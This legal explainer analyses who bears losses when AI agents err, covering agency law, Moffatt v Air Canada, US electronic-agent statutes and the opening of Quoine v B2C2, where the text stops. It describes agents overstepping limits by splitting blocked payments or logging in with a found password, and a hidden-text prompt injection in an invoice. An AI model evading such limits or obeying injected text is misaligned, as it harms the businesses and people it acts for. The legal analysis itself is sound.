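# Legal liability when AI agents exceed permissions, disclose confidential data or make bad trades

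## How AI agents cause loss and what a claimant must prove

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as email, databases, payment systems and trading accounts. Businesses run agents that write and test code, answer customers, buy goods and move money. An agent can cause a loss directly, for example by sending a mistaken payment before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's mistake is usually wrong text that a person can check or ignore.

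Courts decide who bears a loss caused by an AI agent mainly under rules that predate the technology: contract law, the tort of negligence (a claim for harm caused by another's carelessness) and data-protection law. Few judgments deal with AI agents. The Australian law firm Mallesons knew of no Australian case on liability for an agent's acts when it wrote its guide *Agentic AI* in early 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* finds that very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from cases about people and from a handful of disputes about simpler software.

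### From goal to tool call

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts these additions into planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones; memory, which stores information outside the model; and tool use, which lets the model use outside programs. A tool call is a request from the agent to one of those programs to do something, such as send an email, delete a file or place an order.

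Mallesons distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the next tool based on what the last one returned, and it may retry a failed call. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), relies on the same traits: some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets. The framework also states that there is no consensus on a definition.

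Suppose a furniture importer in England with a dozen employees subscribes to an AI agent and connects it to the company mailbox, the shared files and an online account that makes payments and exchanges currency. On Monday the office manager types, "Pay the supplier invoices due this week and let the suppliers know." The agent plans to find the invoices, check them against the purchase orders, pay them and confirm the payments. It searches the mailbox and gets eleven messages back. The agent adds their text to the model's input alongside the manager's instruction, so the model receives outsiders' words through the same channel as the manager's. The agent opens the order spreadsheet and finds that ten invoices match. It makes ten payment calls and receives ten reference numbers.

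The eleventh invoice is for £300 more than the order, and the instruction doesn't cover that. The agent might stop and ask, pay the lower sum, pay the higher one or write to the supplier, and it may not do the same thing next week. It then emails the suppliers and reports that the job is done. The importer bought the agent so that nobody would have to approve each step, but without those approvals its lawyers will struggle to say whose act each step was.

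### Four failures

The simplest failure is a misread instruction. Suppose the agent takes "due this week" to include invoices that arrived this week but are payable in sixty days. It pays £38,000 early, and the importer cannot meet its payroll, even though every tool worked as its makers intended. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "errant tool problem". One of their examples is a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. They note that a shopper who sends somebody out for eggs presumably wants the best price, but during a shortage after bird flu the best price may be absurd, and the shopper has not said whether to pay it or come home without eggs.

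A wrong tool call is a different fault, in which the agent has the right task but sends the wrong request. For example, it might send a delete command when the plan is to archive a folder, or pay the right supplier using bank details from an out-of-date file. Mallesons says that more than a few developers have lost code to an agent this way.

An agent exceeds a permission when it gets past a technical limit that someone has set. Suppose the importer's account blocks any payment by the agent above £5,000. When the account refuses payment of a £14,000 invoice, the agent splits it into three payments, or finds the manager's password in the shared files and logs in as her. According to Mallesons, developers have built many agents to solve problems, so these agents attempt workarounds when they meet an obstacle, "sometimes even hacking their way around security measures". The refused payment and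 the workaround would be useful evidence to both sides in litigation, because they show that the importer set a limit and that it was easy to defeat.

The last failure is disclosure of data, which can happen by accident or by attack. The agent might accidentally attach a spreadsheet of every supplier's bank details to one supplier's confirmation. In an attack, an invoice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the payroll file to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Mallesons attributes the danger to the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside world. The importer's agent has all three, as almost any office agent must. The firm cites a demonstration in which security researchers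 used a single email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

Any of the first three failures can produce a bad trade. The importer owes a supplier $20,000, and the manager tells the agent to "cover the dollar invoices". The agent may misread this and buy enough dollars for the whole year. It may read the instruction correctly but add a zero to the order, or sell dollars instead of buying them. Or it may reach a daily limit and get around it by placing several small orders. If the dollar drops overnight, the importer can lose the same amount from any of these failures, but different people are probably responsible. If the instruction was vague, the importer is mainly to blame. If the connection to the currency service was faulty, the fault probably lies with whoever built it, and if small orders could get around the limit, it probably lies with whoever designed the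 limit.

An AI agent can also make bad trades without any technical fault. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model run a small office shop, where the agent turned down good offers, was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

A claimant therefore needs the record of tool calls before deciding whom to sue. Kolt notes that developers can build agents to keep detailed logs automatically, which isn't possible with human employees. He cautions that the model's written reasoning, which is part of those logs, may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The reasoning is thus weaker evidence than the list of calls, which is good evidence of what the agent did.

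### Instructions, permission and authority

An agent's instructions are what someone told it to do, its permissions are what the computer system lets it do, and its authority is what the law treats it as entitled to do on another's behalf. People tend to conflate the three when they say after an accident that the agent "was allowed" to do something, or that it was not. In the example, the manager told the agent to pay this week's invoices. Its permissions let it pay anyone up to £5,000 at a time and read every email in the company. Judging by the manager's words and the company's habits, its authority covered only genuine invoices from suppliers the company had dealt with before.

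An agent's legal authority is usually narrower than its technical access. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed long before AI agents that the purposes for which someone may use a delegated power are narrower than those for which they could use it. A successful login is therefore weak evidence that the agent had authority to act as it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical standards for agents can establish that a system authorised the agent, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible for it.

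An agent's legal authority can also be wider than what its system permits it to do. If the importer announces on its website that its purchasing assistant can agree orders up to £20,000, a supplier that receives an emailed acceptance for £12,000 may well have a contract, even though the payment system would block the payment.

American lawyers usually take their definitions of authority from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person who delegates, designates or implies through words or conduct, as the agent reasonably understands them when acting. Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal did not state explicitly.

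Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone without giving further direction. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of direction, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive one. In an earlier version of the example, the boss sets a limit of $100. An assistant who then spends $150 has exceeded any authority and would personally owe the extra $50.

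*Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, finds that a software agent has express authority when a user grants it through a command or settings, and implied authority when the user has repeatedly let it perform a category of task without intervening. If the agent pays slightly inflated invoices for six months and nobody objects, the importer has probably expanded the agent's authority.

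Apparent authority, which English and Australian lawyers often call ostensible authority, protects outsiders who deal with an agent. In US law, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and the belief is based on something the principal said or did. A human agent cannot create it simply by claiming to have it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the distinction between actual and apparent authority to a customer-service chatbot. Scripts and protocols fix the chatbot's actual authority, while its apparent authority depends on what the business has led customers to believe. The business cannot rely on a secret limit against a customer who had no reason to suspect one.

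Under the Restatement, ratifying an earlier act means affirming it, and the act then takes effect as if an agent had done it with actual authority (American Law Institute, *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*). Suppose the importer's agent orders forty desks that nobody wanted. The company has affirmed nothing if the manager finds out and sends them back, but if she knows the facts and sells the desks at a profit, it has very likely ratified the purchase and must pay for them.

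Ratification fits software less neatly than law-firm guides tend to suggest. The same note describes a case about unlawful text-message advertising, in which a US federal appeals court held that defendants could not ratify the act of a company that was not their agent. If a program cannot be an agent at all, a strict reading of that rule might mean that nobody can ratify a program's act. Courts would more probably treat keeping the desks as the importer's own acceptance of the deal.

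### Why a person must answer for software

A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court as a party. Software is not a legal person. Thomson Geer's *The rise of the machines* states that in Australia AI agents cannot owe duties, enter into contracts or be sued in their own name. For England and Wales, the fullest treatment is the legal statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology. The Taskforce, which published the statement on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), also concluded that AI has no legal personality.

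An employer in England is often vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, meaning that it is liable even if it was not at fault. Whittaker, who sat on the Taskforce's expert group, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because no other person committed the wrong. But an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acted wrongfully while using AI. So a supplier whose bank details the agent has leaked does better to look for a careless person, such as a manager who connected the agent to the whole file store when the task needed one folder.

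The statement does not bind courts, although they have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. It also does not cover data protection or contract formation, so it does not settle whether a company is bound by the deals its AI agent makes.

Every claim about an AI agent therefore requires attribution, which means persuading the court to treat what the software did as the act of a person or company. Claims about human conduct can often skip this step. Blycha and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism attributes acts reliably or quickly enough when agents from several organisations deal with one another, and they call this the "legal attribution gap". They are also proposing a registry and software architecture to fill it, so their claim that existing law cannot manage the risk deserves some caution. The Taskforce reached nearly the opposite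 conclusion about English common law. Attribution looks manageable for a single agent with a known owner, like the importer's. The argument for a gap is more convincing where four companies' agents have passed a task between them and no log covers the whole chain.

### Instrument or agent

There are two main ways to make the attribution. One treats the program as its user's instrument, like a pen or a fax machine. Under the Restatement, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and can be neither principals nor agents. Kolt regards this as the apparent consensus but shows that it has less support than one might expect. The Restatement dates from 2006 and limits the statement with the words "at present". Its drafters cited one article in support and left out earlier scholarship to the contrary.

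The instrument view works very well for a supplier. The importer's software sent the order, so the importer sent it, and no one has to investigate what the agent had authority to do. Statutes on "electronic agents" in the United States and Canada, which let automated systems form contracts, are consistent with this view. But an AI agent, unlike a pen, can write messages its owner did not compose. If all of them are the importer's own acts, its exposure has no natural limit, and it must turn to other doctrines, such as mistake, when the agent agrees to something absurd. The view also weakens the safeguard against agents vouching for their own authority. If the importer's agent emails a supplier that it can approve purchases up to £50,000, a court that treats it only as an instrument may take the statement as the importer's own assurance, whereas it would give the same claim from a human agent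 no weight.

The alternative is to borrow from agency law, the rules about people who act for others. Some scholars would borrow nearly all of it. Kolt cites John Fischer, who argued in the 1990s that the same law should apply when a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, and Matthew Scherer, who thinks agency law already allows for agents who have discretion and depart from their instructions. Kolt also cites two scholars who disagree. Anthony Bellia thought the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the response to unexpected acts by algorithms.

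Kolt does not ask courts to apply agency law to software. He uses it to identify the problems of information, discretion and loyalty that any delegation creates. Desai and Riedl are firmer, saying that agency law helps "only by analogy". They treat it as a list of harms to avoid, which engineers can then prevent by limiting what other programs will accept from an agent and by training models better. They also fear that calling software an agent could lead to legal personhood for software, which would shield the companies behind it. They differ from Kolt in emphasis. He describes AI agents as actors and no longer mere tools, while they insist that agents are fundamentally software. They also complain that an earlier draft of his article neglected third parties, whom agency law exists partly to protect. That complaint is fair for questions of liability, since third parties bring many of the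 claims.

The analogy is attractive because it raises questions of degree: what a reasonable assistant would have understood by "cover the dollar invoices", what the currency dealer could reasonably have believed, and whether the importer kept the profit once it knew what had happened. A theory that treats the AI agent as an instrument has no obvious place for these questions.

This approach has considerable drawbacks, though. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt warns that establishing what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. A court would have to ask what a sensible person in the agent's place would have understood. A human agent who overspends also owes the principal the excess, but software has no money, so the importer must absorb the $50 loss or find a claim against the company that sold it the agent.

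The most serious objection is that operators could escape liability, because in ordinary agency law a principal is generally not liable for acts outside the agent's actual and apparent authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, concludes that the doctrine stops being useful where AI is fastest, most autonomous and most opaque. Kolt also acknowledges that if liability depends on control, an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its agent less.

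On the instrument view, the importer whose currency order had an extra zero bought $200,000. The agency view gives the same result, provided the dealer saw an ordinary order from a customer's connected account and had no reason to doubt it. Both views give the same result for routine transactions, but they differ when the order was strange on its face, when the dealer knew of the limit, or when the agent reached the account with a stolen password. In those cases the agency questions seem better because they address what each side knew. Mallesons, which classes agents as IT systems and not as legal agents, advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for whatever their agents do. That advice is prudent, but it goes a little further than the authorities so far support.

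### Parties and claims

Kolt borrows the phrase "many hands problem" to describe how many people may have contributed to an agent's mistake. The developer is the company that made the AI model behind the importer's agent. The vendor sells the agent as a product or service, and may be the same company. The importer is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the office manager is the user. The supplier or currency dealer on the other side of a deal is the counterparty. An outsider has no dealings with any of them but is harmed anyway, such as a business whose website the agent disables with repeated requests. An employee whose salary appears in the leaked payroll file also has her own claim, because the data is about her.

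Which claim is open to each depends on a few elements.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (England; US law is broadly similar) | A binding agreement with the defendant; a breach of it; loss that the breach caused and that is not too remote | The importer sues the vendor; a supplier sues the importer |
| Negligence (England) | A duty of care; a failure to take reasonable care; foreseeable harm that the failure caused | The outsider sues the importer or the vendor |
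| Data protection (EU and UK GDPR, Article 82) | An infringement of the Regulation; material or non-material damage; a causal link between them | The employee sues the importer |

Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that contracts will generally be the main basis for dividing losses among the companies in an AI supply chain, and that the presence of AI poses no special difficulty. But a vendor's standard contract often caps its liability, so a customer that loses £40,000 may recover only the equivalent of a few months' fees. A contract also generally binds only those who made it, so the supplier in the example has no contractual claim against the vendor, and the importer has none against a developer it never dealt with.

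Claimants without a contract can sue in negligence. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the requirements as a duty of care, breach and resulting harm, and says these should be easy to apply in many AI cases. They are unlikely to be easy to apply to a bad trade, which causes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. English courts are reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from such loss.

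Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, the usual defendant is the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data is used. Here that is the importer. The vendor may be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf and is liable in fewer situations. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove the infringement caused them damage, but that even minor damage is enough. The claim belongs to the people the data describes, so if the leaked file holds only the importer's price list, the importer must sue under other law.

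Product liability, which makes a producer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, is of limited help to claimants who suffer losses caused by AI agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products, and member states must bring it into national law by December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and certain lost data, so a company cannot use it to recover losses from a bad trade. The European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, leaving fault-based claims largely to national law. In the UK, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software, according to Whittaker, and the Law Commission intends to review the point.

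## Air Canada's chatbot and promises a company did not authorise

In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells a customer. The case concerned what Air Canada's chatbot said about a discount on two plane tickets. The chatbot could answer questions but could not spend money or agree to anything. For software that does make agreements, the closest law is a pair of American statutes from 1999 and 2000, whose drafters were thinking mainly of online bookshops and stock-ordering computers.

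### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

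Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home, and the airline refused it. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt claimed C$880 without a lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

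Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument would have been weak even for a human employee, because employers in Canada are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

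Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. He treated the software as the company's instrument, and did not ask what authority it had because his reasoning did not depend on the answer.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. This claim is useful to people misinformed by software because it lets them recover pure economic loss, which ordinary negligence rarely does. Rivers took its five elements from a Supreme Court of Canada decision.

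The tribunal member found a duty of care in the commercial relationship between a service provider and its customer. He explained this in one sentence, and these facts hardly required more. A travel blogger who was not a customer, but who repeated the chatbot's answer and had to compensate his readers, would have struggled much more to establish that duty.

Nobody seriously disputed that the statement was misleading. It contradicted the airline's own page, and the airline had admitted as much by email.

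The finding of carelessness has the thinnest reasoning. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, because the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Those are good reasons for a customer to trust the chatbot, but they do not identify anything the airline did wrong in building or checking it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regrets that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada had given the tribunal no evidence about the nature of its chatbot. With no account of how the airline tested the software or how often it made mistakes, one wrong answer was enough for a finding of carelessness. A company with test results and error logs could credibly argue that it had taken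 reasonable care, and a ruling against such a company would show far more about what the standard of care requires.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because a customer has no way of knowing that one section of a website is accurate and another is not. The airline's best argument was that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. That argument is weak against a traveller booking on the day of a death, but it might work better against a company whose purchasing staff placed a large order based on a chatbot's summary without opening the linked terms.

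The last element was loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. He put the price paid at C$1,630.36 and the cost at bereavement rates, with taxes and charges, at C$979.48, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02. (The components listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88. Two of the additions are C$10 out, both in the airline's favour.)

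Damages for a false statement are meant to put the claimant where they would have been if nobody had made it. If Moffatt would otherwise have stayed at home, that amount is not obviously the price of two tickets less the bereavement fare. Moffatt received, in substance, the discount the chatbot had described. A court enforcing a contract would have reached much the same figure, so Air Canada ended up honouring a promise that nobody at the company had authorised.

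Air Canada also relied on its tariff, its standard terms for carrying passengers, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The tribunal did not decide whether a clear term disclaiming the chatbot's answers would have protected the airline.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* page. Its decisions do not bind courts. A judge considering whether to take a claim away from the tribunal may ask whether the issue is important enough for a court to decide it "to establish a precedent", according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*. On 26 August 2026, the province's Court of Appeal confirmed that the tribunal could hear passengers' compensation claims,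 disagreeing with a lower court's 2025 ruling, according to a notice from the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Law firms sometimes overstate the case's importance. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* cites it as proof that "courts in at least one jurisdiction" have held a company liable for a chatbot's statement. Courts may well find the reasoning persuasive, particularly in consumer cases, but none has had to follow it.

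The facts limit the ruling more than the forum does. The chatbot described a policy, and Moffatt then bought tickets at the ordinary price. The chatbot did not sell a ticket for C$380 or approve a refund. If it had, the main question would have been whether Air Canada had made a contract, and Moffatt would not have needed to prove carelessness.

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit had already ruled on an action taken by a company's computer in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972). Alfred Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse before he had an accident that killed a pedestrian at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969. Later that morning he posted a cheque for the premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. The company's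 computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the crash. State Farm blamed the computer. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company to the policy.

Sookman treats this holding as similar to *Moffatt*, and both tribunals readily attributed the software's output to the company. But the Tenth Circuit relied on narrower grounds. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the reinstatement notice went out, and the company did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that he had no cover. The court also reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that its programmers supply, which was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1969 but poorly describes software that chooses its own next step.

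### Contracts that no person reviewed

In most of the United States, a company can no longer escape a contract merely because no human looked at it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances.

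UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated system that can start or respond to a transaction without an individual reviewing what it does. The drafters describe it in their official comments as a tool of the person who uses it, and despite the name, they did not mean an agent in the legal sense. An AI agent that orders goods clearly fits the definition.

Section 14 then provides that two parties' electronic agents may form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human may also form a contract. The terms depend on the ordinary law that applies to the contract. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* puts the rule into state law in nearly the same words.

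Judges might otherwise have objected that a contract normally requires two parties who intend to make it, and that a program has no intentions the law recognises. The section removes this objection. The drafters explain in their comment on section 14 that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". For example, a warehouse owner who sets a computer to reorder bolts when stocks run low has already agreed to buy them.

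Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* (2011), a contract in interstate or foreign commerce cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound. A state that has enacted the uniform version of UETA can apply that instead. E-SIGN defines an electronic agent almost as UETA does, but specifies that the agent acts without human review "at the time of the action or response". An agent's purchase on Thursday therefore still counts as the act of an electronic agent even if a manager approved the shopping list on Monday.

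### When the program does something unforeseen

Neither statute clearly settles what happens when the agent does something its user did not expect or had forbidden. UETA's introductory note comes closest, stating that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anybody reviewed the transaction. Read alone, that sentence makes the user liable for everything the agent does.

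The enacted text is more qualified. Section 14 says a contract "may be formed", which leaves room for cases in which it is not. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and its effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. The same introductory note states that UETA is not a general contracting statute. The drafters' main illustrations involve machines that follow their programming, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when its information falls within programmed limits. One comment describes a buyer's system that turns an order for 100 widgets into an order for 1,000, but treats this as a change in transmission, which the Act leaves largely to the law of mistake.

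The drafters accepted in their comment on the definition that later machines might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to read the definition accordingly. That helps to bring AI agents within the statute, but it does not settle how a judge should treat a purchase that the user had prohibited.

E-SIGN is even less helpful. Its rule depends on attribution, which is exactly what the parties would be arguing about.

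Proskauer sees another problem with the idea that intention flows from programming and use. In 1999 the business that used an ordering system had often also set its rules. Today a developer trains the model, a vendor builds the product and a customer types the instruction, and their interests can differ. The firm imagines a shopping tool built to favour a retailer that has a deal with the developer. If the tool buys its user an overpriced product, the programming and the use reflect different intentions.

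The firm also doubts the drafters' reason for making users responsible, which was that a tool "has no independent volition of its own". AI agents may weaken that premise, but users should probably still be responsible. A company that connects an agent to a supplier's ordering system chooses to risk a bad order and can limit that risk, while the supplier can usually do neither.

Proskauer likewise reads UETA as making users responsible by default, with room for argument on unusual facts. One of its examples is an agent told to buy running shoes for under $100 that buys a pair from Britain for £250. New York's statute does not mention electronic agents, though the firm thinks courts there could draw on E-SIGN or UETA.

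Venable notes that American courts have yet to rule definitively on such cases. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports Professor Hoffman's view that courts have always adapted old doctrine to new technology case by case, but it leaves open whether that will be enough. English lawyers face similar uncertainty. Technology's Legal Edge's *You're Only Liable Twice* says that an AI agent that exceeds its powers raises questions of apparent authority, which principals can find difficult to disprove.

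### A $40,000 order under a $10,000 limit

Suppose a hotel in Massachusetts connects an AI purchasing agent to its account with a linen wholesaler. The manager types, "Restock bed linen for the summer. Spend at most $10,000." That would buy 200 sets at the usual wholesale price of $50 a set. The wholesaler's website offers 800 sets for $40,000. The agent calculates that prices are likely to rise and accepts the offer. The quoted price is correct, and no employee on either side has read the order.

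The hotel very probably owes nothing if the wholesaler knew of the limit, perhaps because the hotel had written to say that its purchasing software could not commit it to more than $10,000. The agent then had no apparent authority for the deal, because the hotel had told the wholesaler about the limit. Treating the agent as a mere tool should lead to the same result, because under section 9 the effect of the order depends on its context, which includes the letter. A court would not cut the order down to 200 sets either, because the wholesaler never offered 200 sets on those terms and the hotel never accepted them.

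It is harder to establish what a seller knew about a buyer's limits when both sides use software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols through which a shopping agent can send a seller the limits of its authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, proposes a verifiable chain of authority for the same purpose. Suppose the hotel's agent sent the $10,000 cap with the order, and the wholesaler's system stored it in a field that no employee opened. Under section 15 of UETA, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it. Receiving a record is not quite the same as knowing what is in it, but in *Bockhorst* the Tenth Circuit treated facts that would lead a prudent person to inquire as notice of what the inquiry would have revealed. A wholesaler that invites orders from software and ignores the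 limits sent with them should therefore have a weak case.

If the limit appeared only in the manager's instruction, the wholesaler has a much stronger case. The hotel opened the account, gave the agent access to it and let it order on credit, which would lead most sellers to believe that an order of this kind was genuine. Riedl and Desai explain that the rule exists because managing apparent authority is the principal's job, and because nobody could safely trade with agents if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

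According to Blycha and colleagues, principals typically try to escape liability by arguing either that no relationship of principal and agent existed or that the agent acted outside its authority. The hotel could try either argument. With software, the first tends to fail because if the program was not an agent, it was the hotel's tool, and the order was the hotel's own. The second fails against a seller who reasonably believed that the program had authority.

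Still, the size of the order matters. If the hotel had never spent more than $3,000 at a time, an automated order for $40,000 might have looked odd enough that the wholesaler should have called to check. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, ask whether shopping agents are now so widely known to be unreliable that customers accept the risk by using them. That reputation can also hurt the wholesaler, because a seller who knows these programs make mistakes has more reason to query a strange order. The hotel might also try to undo the contract for mistake, which is a separate and difficult argument.

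When a person exceeds their authority, the law usually treats them as having warranted that they had it, so the seller can sue them. Software cannot give an enforceable warranty, so if its order does not bind the hotel, the wholesaler may have nobody to sue.

Even if the order is binding, the hotel may owe less than the full $40,000. If it refuses delivery and the wholesaler resells all 800 sets at $42 each, the wholesaler can recover the $8 difference on each set under ordinary US sales law. That comes to $6,400, plus reasonable expenses such as storage, minus any costs the wholesaler saved.

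The hotel can become liable by keeping the goods, even if the wholesaler knew of the agent's limit. If the manager sees the $40,000 invoice, realises what the agent has done and has the staff unpack the linen anyway, she has ratified the purchase and the hotel owes the full price. She cannot ratify only part of the purchase, by keeping 200 sets and sending back 600, unless the wholesaler agrees.

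The case is harder if nobody at the hotel notices the problem. A porter signs for the cartons, the housekeepers put the linen on the beds and the invoice goes unread for six weeks. Ratification requires knowledge, and the porter knew nothing about a spending limit. But the Tenth Circuit attributed what one part of State Farm knew to another, and here the delivery note and the manager's instruction would together have revealed the problem. If a court still found no ratification, it would probably make the hotel pay a reasonable price for the linen it had used.

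Forkast reported in July 2026 that an American Arbitration Association paper warned that ratification could inadvertently bind companies to deals outside their agents' limits. The danger seems modest for a single large purchase, because somebody will normally notice a $40,000 bill in time to object. It is more serious for a company whose agents make hundreds of small purchases a week and whose staff have stopped reading the reports. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a customer who could have corrected an order but did not has arguably adopted it, so a confirmation screen that employees click through without reading could help the seller.

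Once the hotel has to pay, it will try to recover the money from the vendor that sold it the agent. Suppose it uses 200 sets and resells the other 600 at $35 each, losing $9,000. Proskauer expects courts to begin with the vendor's terms of service. It found that the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and required the user to cover claims arising from its use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms that put all the responsibility on users may be open to challenge as unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. American courts are usually less receptive to that argument from a business than from a consumer, so the hotel will probably bear most of the $9,000 loss itself.

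## Quoine v B2C2 and deals made by software at the wrong price

A company whose software has agreed to a terrible price can try to escape the contract by proving a mistake. Judges developed that defence for people, and it usually depends on what the other side knew when the contract was made. When two programs trade with each other unattended, no person knows about the contract at that moment. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, in what was, as far as its judges knew, the first case to raise the defence about algorithmic trading.

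### How a password change led to the trades

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that customers always have someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades there. One of Quoine's programs collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders.

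On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. It raised no alarm because the warning setting was off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders.

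Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to speculate. The exchange's software continually checked whether their collateral covered their loans, using the prices at which they could buy ether back. With few sellers left, those prices soared, and the collateral no longer appeared to cover the loans. On the night of 19 April the software automatically began buying ether for both customers at the best price available, however high.

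The seller was B2C2, another trading company. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the software, knew it would fail without orders, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When the orders ran out, the software used the fallback price. B2C2's offers became the cheapest on the exchange, and the exchange matched the forced purchases with them.

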